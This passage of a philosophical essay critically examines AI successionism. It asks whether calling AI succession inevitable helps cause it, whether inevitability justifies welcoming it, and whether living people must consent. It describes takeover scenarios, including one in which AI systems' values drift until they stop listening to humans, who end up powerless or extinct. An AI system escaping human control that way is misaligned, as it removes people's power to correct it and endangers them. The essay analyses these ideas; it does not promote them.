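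It is consistent to recruit people to help bring about an outcome you consider inevitable, because its timing may still be open and people can care about timing. Marx made this point in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. They want to hasten it because they expect it to produce cures for people who are alive now. If AI were going to cure a disease in 2040, someone dying of it would have good reason to want the cure in 2035.

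But if recruits can bring automation forward, people who refuse to be recruited can delay it, at least by the difference between what they would have contributed and what whoever takes the job instead contributes. In a field as short of talent as Drago describes, that difference may be large. A recruiter can also offer people influence over the form that AI takes, but Barnett and colleagues can hardly make this offer, because they think that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way whatever it chooses. Drago is therefore wrong that recruiting people to work on something inevitable is self-contradictory, but anyone who defends it by saying that recruits speed up automation has to concede that individual choices affect when succession happens.

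Talk of inevitability may also help bring AI about by attracting investment. *The inevitability fetish*, an essay written from the political left, argues that technology leaders stress inevitability because they could not otherwise raise the money for data, computing power and energy, and that without this money AI would be less inevitable. The essay offers no evidence of how much such talk sways investors, who might invest just as much if they merely thought AI would be profitable.

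Biggs's account of Charles Ponzi's fraud in 1920 shows that belief alone can keep an investment scheme growing. By January an agent of Ponzi's had persuaded seventeen people to invest an average of a hundred dollars each. Ponzi paid their returns out of later investors' money. Those returns convinced others, and in July about twenty thousand people invested. The scheme had no business behind it, yet it collapsed only after a newspaper discovered that Ponzi had previously been arrested for fraud. AI companies do use investors' money to build technology, so a boom that began with an exaggerated forecast could produce the technology the forecast predicted.

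The forecast would affect regulators mainly by discouraging them. Politicians who believe that controls on AI can only delay the inevitable have less reason to pursue them, and less reason to expect foreign governments to do so, though they might still want the delay. The claim that resistance is futile is most useful to people who oppose regulation for other reasons. In the abstract of his UCLA lecture, Sutton both called succession inevitable and opposed centralised control.

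The people building AI can also become discouraged. Teslo writes that the lab employee who told her superintelligence was now unstoppable said it as casually as if he were talking about the tides. He sounded to her as though someone else had already decided humanity's future. She had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay in November 2026. She found this way of thinking common, and met many people who regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

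It is odd that the employee feels resigned, since he is one of the people whose work will settle the matter. If he and a few hundred others each keep working because they think leaving would change nothing, their belief helps to sustain what they regret. But Teslo's evidence is a handful of conversations. Biggs's test is whether these people would act differently if they thought superintelligence could be stopped, and some of them might stay for the salary or because the work interests them. They are also resigned to a handover rather than to replacement.

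### Do people come to approve of what they expect?

A forecast could also change the game's payoffs. If expecting succession makes people like it more, a developer's payoff for racing alone might rise from 3 to above 4, turning an assurance game into one where racing is the better choice whatever others do. Psychologists have tested for this effect, though in settings very different from AI.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, ran their first study in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. They gave 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University a questionnaire that began with a forecast from a supposed group of experts. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated, on a nine-point scale,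 how desirable each man's presidency would be.

Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher the more likely each seemed to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also rated Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .07). People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

In the second study, 203 Stanford students each read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or very small. Students rated very large changes, even increases, as more desirable the more likely they were. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of very small ones. Students always preferred decreases to increases, so expecting an increase only made them mind it less.

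These results suggest that people adjust most to the outcomes that matter most to them, and succession would matter a great deal. But a forecast can fulfil itself only by changing what people do, and Kay and colleagues measured ratings on a questionnaire. A Republican who rated Gore a little higher might still have voted against him.

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, later looked at what happens when an expected change actually arrives. Her *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) describes three field studies, and Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives their sizes:

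- San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 others the following week, and the second group liked it more.
- Ontario banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. Laurin asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in those places, then asked 127 of them again just before the ban and 121 just after it. Only those who answered after the ban gave lower figures than they had the first time.
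- Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after his inauguration. After the inauguration they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative.

The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the change in attitudes to Trump appeared even among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. Laurin concludes that people rationalise a new situation more once it has begun than while they are only expecting it.

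If most of the adjustment comes after a handover, forecasts have less effect than Kay and colleagues' results might suggest, because approval that arrives afterwards can't have helped cause the handover. That would weaken the objection to calling succession inevitable. But a handover could happen in stages, as companies and then governments pass more of their decisions to AI systems. People might get used to each stage once it was in place, and so resist the next one less.

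An earlier pair of experiments shows that hearing "inevitable" rather than "very likely" may matter a great deal. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Students who thought the change was certain supported it more than students who read nothing about a government decision, while those who thought it was only likely supported it less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

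In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or India. Those who thought a US ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who thought officials might still vote it down said that it mattered more, even if they had read that the chance of this was quite small. Reading about a ban in India had neither effect.

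If people respond to succession in the same way, calling it certain would make them accept it, while calling it 95% likely would make them fight it. That would be a strong reason to object to the word "inevitable" in particular. However, Kay and colleagues' students came to object less to a fee increase even when it was only 80% likely, so uncertainty doesn't always provoke resistance. Laurin and colleagues also warn that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise even when they are certain, such as a government's announcement that it will arrange all marriages. Human extinction would surely be harder to accept than that, so the effect is more plausible for a comfortable handover than for replacement.

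This field of research also has problems with replication. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. In that type of experiment, people argue for something they disagree with, and researchers check whether their opinions shift to match. The attempt failed. *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records that researchers in Japan failed in 2026 to reproduce a 2005 study by Kay and colleagues on how people defend the social order. These failures concern the theories behind the election and tuition experiments, not the experiments themselves.

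None of these experiments was about AI. Researchers could test the effect directly by telling some people that superintelligence is certain, others that it is likely and others that governments could prevent it, and then comparing how many in each group would sign a petition or take a job at an AI company.

### Why inevitability stories spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit offers an explanation of why people would take up the idea. He treats ideas as competing for space in people's minds, and argues that an idea can spread because it relieves mental tension, whether or not it is true. He thinks AI produces a lot of this tension. People who build it want to see themselves as good, but most of them know the arguments that it could be catastrophic. Everyone else faces the prospect of becoming obsolete or dying. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and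 they have learned from the last few centuries that technological progress usually makes life better.

Believing that succession is inevitable eases several of these tensions at once. An engineer who thinks it is coming anyway can work on it without feeling to blame, and can see losing to machines as destiny rather than defeat. Kulveit gives the Mechanize essay as an example. His impression is that many large ideologies, including practically all the genocidal ones, claim to know where history is going. He hopes people who understand the process will be more suspicious of any idea that neatly relieves their worries and makes them the hero.

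A commenter beneath the post objected that it is bad form to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments. The commenter would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral one on how ideologies spread, one refuting successionism and one explaining its appeal. The commenter added that someone could write a very similar post about Kulveit's own side, people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit partly agreed, saying that he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom and that he could have used several examples instead of one.

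The objection is right about the order of argument. Kulveit lists some counter-arguments in an appendix, but his explanation can't show that succession is avoidable. It can help someone who already has reason to doubt the forecast and may wonder why so many intelligent people accept it. One possible answer is that they find it comforting. Another commenter doubted this, suggesting that most successionists assume progress is good and never feel any dread to relieve. The employee Teslo met clearly does feel dread, but he didn't relieve it by treating succession as heroic.

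Biggs describes another way for such beliefs to spread, which requires neither comfort nor deceit. Homeopaths who sincerely believe in their remedies get better results than colleagues who have doubts, through the placebo effect, so the believers thrive over time. In the same way, investors and recruits may prefer founders who are certain about the future of AI to those who hedge. The industry would then fill with sincere believers in inevitability.

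### What a forecaster can say in reply

People who predict succession can point out that a forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Merton called such forecasts "suicidal prophecies" and set them aside in a footnote. The best-known possible example is John F. Kennedy's warning in March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear device, though Israel probably had untested weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within months of the warning, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.

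It is hard to know whether Kennedy's warning helped. His numbers may simply have been too high, and a forecast that was wrong from the start looks the same afterwards as one that defeated itself. But a self-defeating forecast needs an audience that wants to avoid the outcome and believes it can. Kennedy described an outcome that his audience wanted to avoid, and by saying that it might happen "unless we are successful", he told them that they could avoid it. Sutton calls succession inevitable and tells people to welcome it, so he gives them neither a reason to avoid it nor any hope that they could. His forecast could still defeat itself if it horrified people who rejected his advice and thought he was wrong about their chances.

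A second reply is that people who warn about AI may have done just as much to speed it up. Warning that a technology could end the world implies that it is extremely powerful, and some listeners will want it for that reason. Others will want to build it first so that somebody worse doesn't. Teslo writes that Elon Musk's interest in AI began as a way to fight Larry Page's successionism, and Musk went on to co-found OpenAI. Teslo adds that Musk now seems to have made peace with the outcome he set out to prevent. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent people to warn of AI catastrophe, had done more than anyone to accelerate the field and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

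These examples show that successionists aren't the only people whose words have unintended effects, but that doesn't excuse talk of inevitability. In the game, a warning can lower the payoff for racing by making people afraid of what they would build, or raise it by making the prize look bigger. A claim that the race is inevitable mostly lowers each side's confidence that the other will hold back, which can only make restraint harder.

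Nearly everyone who calls succession inevitable has very little influence alone, but together they could help bring it about, just as Merton's depositors together broke the bank. Even a tiny influence can matter when the stakes are this high. If a speech raised the chance of replacement by one in a million, it would add about 8,000 expected deaths among people now living. Some speakers also have more influence than others. Real banks survived runs when their large, well-informed depositors stayed calm, and in the debate about AI a Turing Award winner such as Sutton is closer to one of those depositors than to a small saver. When he says that succession is sure to happen, other people have some reason to change their minds.

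The most serious reply is that if Sutton sincerely believes succession is inevitable, it seems wrong to ask him to hide it. If the public heard only the forecasts that experts considered good for it, it would soon stop trusting experts. The harm is also too uncertain to justify concealment, since nobody has measured how calling succession inevitable affects AI development.

But this reply overstates what honesty requires. In the assurance game, the forecast that both developers will race comes true if both believe it, and so does the forecast that both will hold back. A forecaster whom everyone believed would be right whichever one they announced, so accuracy alone would give them no reason to choose the gloomier forecast. If nobody believed the forecaster, they would have to predict what the developers were going to do anyway. Real forecasters are somewhere in between, and can be honest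 by saying what their prediction depends on. Sutton's argument, for instance, supports the forecast that succession will come unless states agree to stop it. He could say that without hiding anything he believes, and his audience would learn that the outcome depends partly on what they do next.

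## From "it will happen" to "it should be welcomed"

Even if Sutton's forecast is correct and nothing anyone says will change the outcome, whether people should welcome succession is still an open question. Everyone will die, but it doesn't follow that people should welcome death, hasten it or stop treating illness. Someone might welcome death because of severe pain or a belief in heaven, but the certainty of death would add nothing to those reasons.

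David Hume described the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He complained that writers on morality begin with ordinary reasoning, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, and then suddenly switch from what is to what ought to be. He wrote that the switch is easy to miss but "of the last consequence", meaning extremely important. A claim about what ought to be expresses something new, so a writer who derives it from claims about what is must explain how it follows. Philosophers call this problem the is-ought gap.

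They usually close the gap with a bridge premise, a value claim that makes the argument valid when added to the facts. "This surgeon can save the patient" doesn't imply that she ought to, but it does when combined with "surgeons ought to save patients when they can". Sutton's opponents also need a value premise to get from the forecast that humans would lose power to the conclusion that this would be bad. Most people accept such a premise so readily that nobody has to state it.

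A few pages earlier, Hume gives an example that resembles succession. An oak drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually outgrows its parent and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child does to a parent, since each destroys what produced it. Nobody blames the sapling, so Hume concludes that the wrongness of killing a parent can't consist in that relation. Similarly, we can't tell from a description of AI systems outgrowing their makers whether anyone has done wrong, or whether the result is good.

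### The missing premise

Sutton sometimes moves from forecast to approval very quickly. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists his four steps and goes straight on to his advice, "We should embrace it". The reporter may have shortened the argument, but Sutton was just as brief in the abstract of his UCLA lecture, where only the words "in which case" connect the forecast to the advice. Written out in full, the argument has a gap in the third line:

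1. Researchers will build beings more intelligent than present-day humans, and those beings will gain most of the world's power and resources.
2. AI succession will therefore happen.
3. (A bridge premise.)
4. People should therefore welcome AI succession.

There are at least five candidates for the bridge premise:

- Nobody can have a duty to prevent what they cannot prevent.
- Futile resistance is wasteful.
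- It is wise to accept the unavoidable.
- Whatever evolution or the universe produces is good.
- More intelligence is better.

The premise about duty is a version of the principle that "ought implies can". The principle is plausible, since nobody has a duty to stop the Sun from burning out. But it excuses people only from what they are unable to do, so it applies here only if succession is inevitable in the fatalist sense, which Sutton's four steps don't support. If people could stop succession but won't, they have no more excuse than a driver who is certain to speed but could slow down. Even if people couldn't prevent succession, the principle would remove only their duty to prevent it. They might still have a duty to delay it or make it gentler, just as a doctor who can't save a patient should still relieve the patient's pain.

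The premise about futile resistance also applies when success is possible but very unlikely, because people can reasonably give up in that case too. How unlikely success has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a campaign had a 1% chance of delaying a handover by ten years. With about eight billion people alive, the expected gain would be 800 million person-years under human control. Anyone who thought a handover would be bad for those people could justify spending a great deal on the campaign.

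At most, these two premises support not resisting succession. They would equally support not resisting an unstoppable asteroid, so they can't be reasons for approval. They don't support accelerating succession either. If it will arrive at the same time whatever people do, helping it along is as wasteful as resisting it, and if people can change when it arrives, resistance isn't futile.

It can be wise to accept something unavoidable without approving of it. Someone with an incurable illness may live better once they stop raging against it, while still thinking it a misfortune. Sutton asks for more than acceptance, since he wants people to feel pride as well as courage. People can face something dreadful with courage, but they take pride in it only if they think it is good. People can also accept an outcome too early, especially if they warm to whatever they expect to happen, as Kay and colleagues'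 experiments suggest.

The biologist T. H. Huxley showed how someone can accept an outcome and still work against it. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he granted that life on Earth would one day decline and that human intelligence could probably never prevent this. But he saw no limit to how far people might improve their conditions before then, a period that could be longer than all of recorded history. He scorned philosophies that teach that everything is already for the best, because they leave nobody any reason to improve anything.

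### What evolution produces

Sutton's description of AI as the universe's next big step suggests the fourth premise, that whatever the universe produces is good. If so, succession is good, but so are smallpox and the asteroid. A treaty that stopped AI research forever would also be good, since the diplomats who signed it would be as much a product of the universe as the researchers. Because every outcome is good under this premise, it can't help anyone decide what to do.

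A defender could make the narrower claim that later stages of development are better than earlier ones. Victorian writers made similar claims about biological evolution, and Huxley gave his lecture partly to answer them. He agreed that people's moral feelings had evolved, but said their immoral feelings had too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Evolution might explain how both kinds of feeling arose, but it gives no new reason to prefer one to the other.

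He blamed a second mistake on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Readers could make the same mistake with Sutton's fourth step. It predicts that the most intelligent beings will be the fittest to gain power, but not that they would use it well.

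Huxley went further and argued that ethical progress depends on "combating" the process of evolution. The Spectator objected in May 1893 that evolution is as much at work in the moral laws that restrain competition as in the teeth of the wolf. The philosopher John Dewey, in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), noted that some of Huxley's wording in the lecture shows he did not think the two were wholly opposed. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use evolution as a moral guide. If evolution produced both the wolf's teeth and the laws against murder, people need some other standard to choose between them.

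G. E. Moore (1903), in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, found that this premise was missing from the work of Herbert Spencer, the philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". Spencer argued that peaceful, cooperative conduct is more evolved than warlike conduct, then claimed to have shown that it has more "ethical sanction". Moore replied that Spencer had shown only that such conduct is more evolved. It might also be better, but Spencer had not proved that.

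Moore added that Spencer gives a different argument elsewhere, in which more evolved conduct is better because it leads to more pleasure. That argument does have a bridge premise, that pleasure is good. But it also needs evidence that more evolved conduct leads to more pleasure, which Moore thought would be extremely difficult to establish.

Moore called the underlying error the naturalistic fallacy. People commit it when they treat "good" as though it meant "pleasant" or "more evolved", for example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains his main argument against this. If "good" just meant "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" would mean only "pleasure is pleasure", and people who say it clearly mean more. In the same way, someone who says the next stage of the universe will be good doesn't just mean that it will be the next stage. Many philosophers think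 the argument proves less than Moore hoped, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. But anyone who thinks being good and being a later stage are the same thing would still have to argue for it.

Moore allowed that evolution might have been progress so far, but people would need to know what counts as better before they could tell. Past progress would also be little guide to the future, because development from lower to higher happened under particular conditions and isn't a law like gravity. Under other conditions, he wrote, the same natural laws could lead to human extinction. So even if the formation of the stars, the planets and life were all improvements, that would be weak evidence that the next big change will be one too.

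### Intelligence and complexity as ultimate values

If more intelligence is always better, succession should be welcomed. But it would then be good even if people could easily avoid it, so its inevitability would be irrelevant. The premise would also imply that a clever tyrant has a better claim to rule than a kinder but less intelligent rival, and that humanity's successors should themselves be replaced whenever somebody builds a slightly more intelligent system.

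Sutton's understanding of intelligence does not support the premise. He told Patel that he likes the definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a system that is very good at inflicting pain is highly intelligent. Whether more intelligence in the world would be good therefore depends on what the intelligent beings want.

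One critic of successionism argues more broadly against treating any such quantity as the source of all value. Technologists often suggest complexity, since everything people care about seems complicated. But one standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a thing, and random noise scores highest on it. Maximizing entropy, a measure of disorder, would produce a cloud of dispersed gas, and minimizing it would leave everything motionless at absolute zero. The critic thinks intelligence avoids a similarly absurd result only because nobody can define it mathematically.

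In fact, computer scientists have proposed mathematical definitions of intelligence. One scores an agent by the reward it would earn across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. This supports the critic's larger point, because the score takes no account of what the agent is rewarded for.

The critic also imagines someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones. The replacement would have more of whatever a visitor says they like about the forest, such as its greenness or its birds. The visitor would still have reason to refuse, because nobody can list everything they value about a forest, and the replacement might lack what they left out.

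Successionists and others have replied that plastic plants are a poor example of a better forest. A better one might have redwood-sized trees, far more wildlife and no ticks, and many people would gladly see it replace some of today's heavily logged woodland. Likewise, people might one day know an AI wiser and more compassionate than they are, and want it to succeed them, without trying to maximise anything. Another reply is that Faggella's idea of a worthy successor is best understood as a question about which processes should shape the future, rather than as a quantity to maximise.

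These replies work against the argument about noise and frozen gas, which refutes only people who want to maximise a formula. But someone who judges successors by everything people ordinarily value can't approve of them just because they will be more intelligent. That person would need to know what the successors will be like, which Sutton's four steps don't describe.

The critic proposes that people are entitled to their goals simply because they have them, and don't need to prove that they deserve to survive. One reply is that the staff of AI companies could say the same about their goals, and so could the AI systems. This reply overlooks the difference between having a goal and imposing it on others. But the person who made it anticipates a rule against aggression, and points out that humans could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights.

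### Why people miss the gap

People also infer "ought" from "is" on much less important subjects. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies "Is"-to-"Ought" Inferences*, trace part of this habit to the way people explain things. Someone who wonders why people give roses on Valentine's Day will probably think first of how beautiful roses are. The real reason has more to do with businesses needing a flower they could import in bulk in February. But when people explain a custom by the nature of the things involved, the custom starts to seem inevitable, and then to seem like how things ought to be.

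Tworek and Cimpian tested this in five studies with 629 adults and children. In the first, 122 adults read about common American habits (for example, that 94% of Americans eat pizza) and rated whether things should be that way or whether it was good that they were. People who preferred explanations based on the nature of things gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.30). Differences in education, reasoning ability, political views and belief in a just world didn't account for the link. The second study, with 112 adults, found the same link for common behaviour but not for uncommon behaviour. The third found it in 80 children aged four to seven, with a correlation of 0.45.

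These three studies couldn't show that the explanations caused the approval, so the last two varied the explanations. In the fourth, 267 adults filled in a questionnaire about everyday facts. One group's version included blunt historical explanations, such as that books and money are rectangular only by accident, and the other group's gave only the facts. The first group then rated the common American habits 5.45 on average on a nine-point scale, and the second group rated them 5.78.

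In the fifth study, 48 children heard explanations of six familiar facts, such as why brides wear white. Some explanations were about the thing itself (white is really bright) and others were historical (an important queen wore white and everyone copied her). On a scale from 0 to 1, the children's approval averaged 0.74 after explanations about the thing itself and 0.66 after historical ones. Approval was lower partly because the historical explanations made the facts seem easier to change.

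The effects are small, and all five studies concern existing customs rather than predictions. Still, they suggest how Sutton's argument might make succession seem right as well as certain. His fourth step explains the outcome by the nature of intelligence, which gains power wherever it appears. Someone could instead explain the same outcome historically, saying that investors in the 2020s put large sums into AI while governments failed to agree on a treaty. If Tworek and Cimpian are right, people who heard the first explanation would be slightly more inclined to approve of succession than people who heard the second, even though the forecast is the same.

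### Sutton's own reasons for approval

None of this would matter much to Sutton if he had good reasons for approval that didn't depend on inevitability. He gave Patel three.

The first is self-understanding. People have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better. Sutton regards intelligence as an essential part of being human, and working out what it is would be a great success for science and the humanities.

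Understanding themselves better would be a success for humans, but they could achieve it without giving up power, just as physicists could understand nuclear fission without anyone dropping a bomb. Humans could also lose power without having learned much about themselves, if companies build a superintelligence that nobody fully understands.

For his second reason, Sutton asks people to take the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without knowing how they work. Parents, for example, can produce intelligent children without understanding intelligence. In Sutton's view, people who design an intelligence do understand it, so they can change it faster and in new ways.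 He predicts that AI systems will eventually design other AI systems, and that replication may stop altogether. He thinks humans should be proud to start this transition.

An age of design would be an enormous change, but that doesn't make it a good one. The most plausible reason to welcome it is that beings who understand how they work can correct their own faults, whereas evolution has left humans with many faults they can't correct. That is a real advantage, but it depends on what the designers count as a fault, since they could remove compassion as easily as cruelty. The age of design also doesn't require succession, because it would have begun even if humans kept control of every AI system they designed.

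The third reason is humanity's record. Sutton said that people who think the present situation is very good will be suspicious of change, whereas he thinks it is "pretty bad". He said humanity may be the best thing so far, but it is far from perfect.

Unlike the other two reasons, humanity's bad record bears directly on who should hold power. Patel answered that Russians in the early 1900s could reasonably want to be rid of the tsar, but should have asked what would replace him before they supported a revolution. A bad record counts in favour of a successor only if the successor is likely to do better. Humans will also design the successors, and if their record is as bad as Sutton thinks, that is a reason to worry about what they will build. Sutton's best reply would be that people often design things that outperform them, and could aim to build beings less cruel than themselves. The case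 for succession would then depend on whether they managed to do so.

Sutton also warned against entitlement, the feeling that humans should always have their way because they were here first. He finds it rather aggressive to insist that the future develop as one wants, because other people want something different and the result is conflict. But anyone who builds a superintelligence also shapes everyone else's future, so putting one in charge seems at least as aggressive as insisting that humans stay in charge.

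The reasons Sutton gave Patel answer the charge that he derives an "ought" from an "is", because they include value premises, such as that self-understanding is good and that humanity's record is poor. The charge still holds against the shorter version of his argument in his UCLA abstract. Other successionists have value premises too, such as the claim that AI systems could enjoy far more happiness in total than humans do. The dispute is then about whether these values are right and whether succession would serve them.

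Inevitability can still be a legitimate consideration in deciding what to do. Moore accepted that a theory of evolution could help people work out what is possible, and a forecast of succession could do the same. Suppose someone rates a future under human control at 10, a peaceful handover at 7 and a violent one at 0. They could arrange a peaceful handover now, or try to keep control and risk a violent one. If trying to keep control has a chance *p* of success, its expected value is 10*p*, so they should arrange the peaceful handover unless *p* is above 70%. This is probably the best argument for the "comfortable retirement" that Sutton once recommended.

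But the forecast changes only which future they should aim for. The peaceful handover is still worth 7, and they would be right to regret losing the future worth 10. The calculation also assumes that the handover is certain to be peaceful. If it had only a 60% chance of staying peaceful, its expected value would be 4.2, and trying to keep control would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 42%.

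### Barnett's forecast and his evaluation

Barnett and colleagues separate the forecast from the evaluation more clearly than Sutton does. After arguing that full automation is inevitable, they say that someone could accept this and still want to delay it. In a separate section, they respond that automation is desirable because it would bring material abundance and longer lives, and might let people eliminate chronic pain, improve their own minds, control their emotions precisely and feel more joy. They conclude that "we should be glad", and they give reasons other than inevitability.

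The is-ought objection therefore fails against the essay, though the essay's case for automation is thin. The section on desirability takes up about a tenth of the text. It claims that the benefits will probably far exceed the costs, without identifying or estimating the costs. Some critics think this imbalance suggests that the authors use inevitability to excuse work they have doubts about. One reader replied that the relative length of the sections is only trivial evidence of what the authors think, which seems right. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the benefits go to humans. They could be reasons to accept a handover in which humans live well, but they count against replacing humans.

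Jan Kulveit has argued that Barnett's own views show how the same forecast can go with opposite evaluations. In 2023 Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. AI systems and robots would go from producing a tenth of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. Humans would retire and hand over the real power while keeping their official titles. The AI systems' values would then drift until the systems stopped listening to humans, who would end up powerless or extinct. Barnett thought this was somewhat likely, though probably not more than 50%, and said it would be "very bad". Kulveit compared this with the 2025 essay and concluded that the forecast was much the same, but that Barnett now called the outcome inevitable and good, and wanted it sooner.

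Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit thought. In another comment from 2023, he had already said that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He still largely agreed with the scenario, but said he had chosen his words poorly and should have distinguished between two ways humans could lose power. He thought it would be bad if AI systems took power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, if humans willingly transferred it through legal and economic processes. He added that he didn't think a pause would do much to prevent a violent takeover.

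Kulveit's comparison is weaker than it looks. The 2023 scenario ended in disempowerment or extinction, while the 2025 essay calls only full automation inevitable, so Barnett wasn't judging the same outcome both times. The other 2023 comment also shows that he already approved of some takeovers. But Kulveit has a point about the wording. In the scenario that Barnett called very bad, humans gave up their power peacefully, and the trouble came later, when the AI systems stopped listening to them. So people could agree to a handover that later became one they would never have accepted. Barnett now thinks a transfer of power is acceptable if humans make it willingly, which raises the question of whose agreement it would need.

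## Whether living people must consent

Many critics of successionism would accept Barnett's condition that humans must transfer power willingly. But "humans" could mean every person, most voters, their governments or the owners of a few companies. The objection from consent is that hardly any of the people who stand to lose by AI succession have agreed to it. As an argument, it runs:

1. People have claims against others killing them, dispossessing them or exposing them to grave risk without their agreement.
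2. AI succession may do all three.
3. Few people have agreed to it.
4. Anyone who brings it about therefore wrongs people, even if the result is good.

A surgeon wrongs a competent patient by operating against her will, even if the operation saves her life. Similarly, a successionist can't answer the consent objection just by showing that AI systems would run the world better.

A violent replacement would kill people, while a handover would take away their share in decisions about the future. Taking away that share can wrong people even though they don't own it as they own a house, just as a coup wrongs the citizens it disenfranchises even if it makes everyone richer. Nobody can be sure beforehand which form succession will take, so attempting a comfortable handover also exposes people to the risk of violent replacement.

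### Risks that nobody agreed to

The first premise can't cover every risk of death. Every car journey slightly endangers pedestrians the driver has never met, and if drivers needed the consent of all of them, nobody could drive.

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which starts from the idea that individuals have rights that others may not violate for the greater good. If injuring someone violates their rights, a one-in-a-million chance of injuring them might do so too, and then almost every activity would be wrong. A theory of rights could allow risks below some threshold, but Nozick saw no principled way to choose one, since a theory of this kind counts even the theft of a penny as a violation. One solution he considered is to allow risky activities as long as whoever carries them out compensates anyone they harm.

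T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People could reasonably reject a principle that let others endanger them carelessly, but not one that allows useful activities with reasonable precautions, because anything stricter would restrict everyone too much. The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic comes fairly close to such a system, because the pedestrians whom drivers endanger often drive too, and they all depend on ambulances and deliveries.

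None of these three philosophers requires everyone's consent to every risk, so the objection succeeds only if succession differs from the risks they allow. The size of the risk to each person isn't enough to distinguish it. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be about the same as an American's lifetime risk of dying in a road crash, which most Americans accept.

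But road accidents kill a few people at a time, so the survivors can compensate the bereaved, find out what went wrong and change the rules. If AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to do this, so Nozick's solution couldn't work. Someone who fears cars can also move to a place with very few of them, but nobody could leave a world that a superintelligence controlled. And while drivers endanger one another, a few thousand people at AI companies would be endangering eight billion. They might reply that everyone would share the benefits, but nobody has yet arranged for this, so Hansson's test isn't met.

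A handover is less extreme, because the people who lost power would still be there to receive compensation. AI rulers might make them all rich. But people who had lost control couldn't enforce the arrangement, so the compensation would last only as long as their rulers' goodwill.

### Four kinds of consent

If succession does need some form of consent, there are at least four candidates.

| | Who decides | What they must know | Whether they can withdraw | What happens to dissenters |
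|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual individual consent | Every person affected | The risks and the alternatives | Only until the change becomes irreversible | Each has a veto |
| Majority decision | Voters | Enough to compare the options | Yes, while a later vote can still undo the result | The majority overrules them, within limits set by their rights |
| Representative decision | Governments and legislatures | What expert advisers can tell them | Yes, while voters can replace them and they still hold power | They lose, but can campaign and go to court |
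| Hypothetical consent | Whoever works out what reasonable people would accept | Everything relevant, by assumption | No, because nobody gave it | Others treat them as if they had agreed |

Actual individual consent is the standard in medicine, where a patient's refusal mostly affects the patient. Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that it doesn't suit projects that affect whole groups, because any member could veto them. If each of the world's roughly six billion adults had a 99.999% chance of agreeing to succession, about 60,000 would still refuse. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out succession in practice, but it would also rule out a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which some people would refuse too. Hansson also objected that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a plan somebody else has drawn up, when they should help draw it up.

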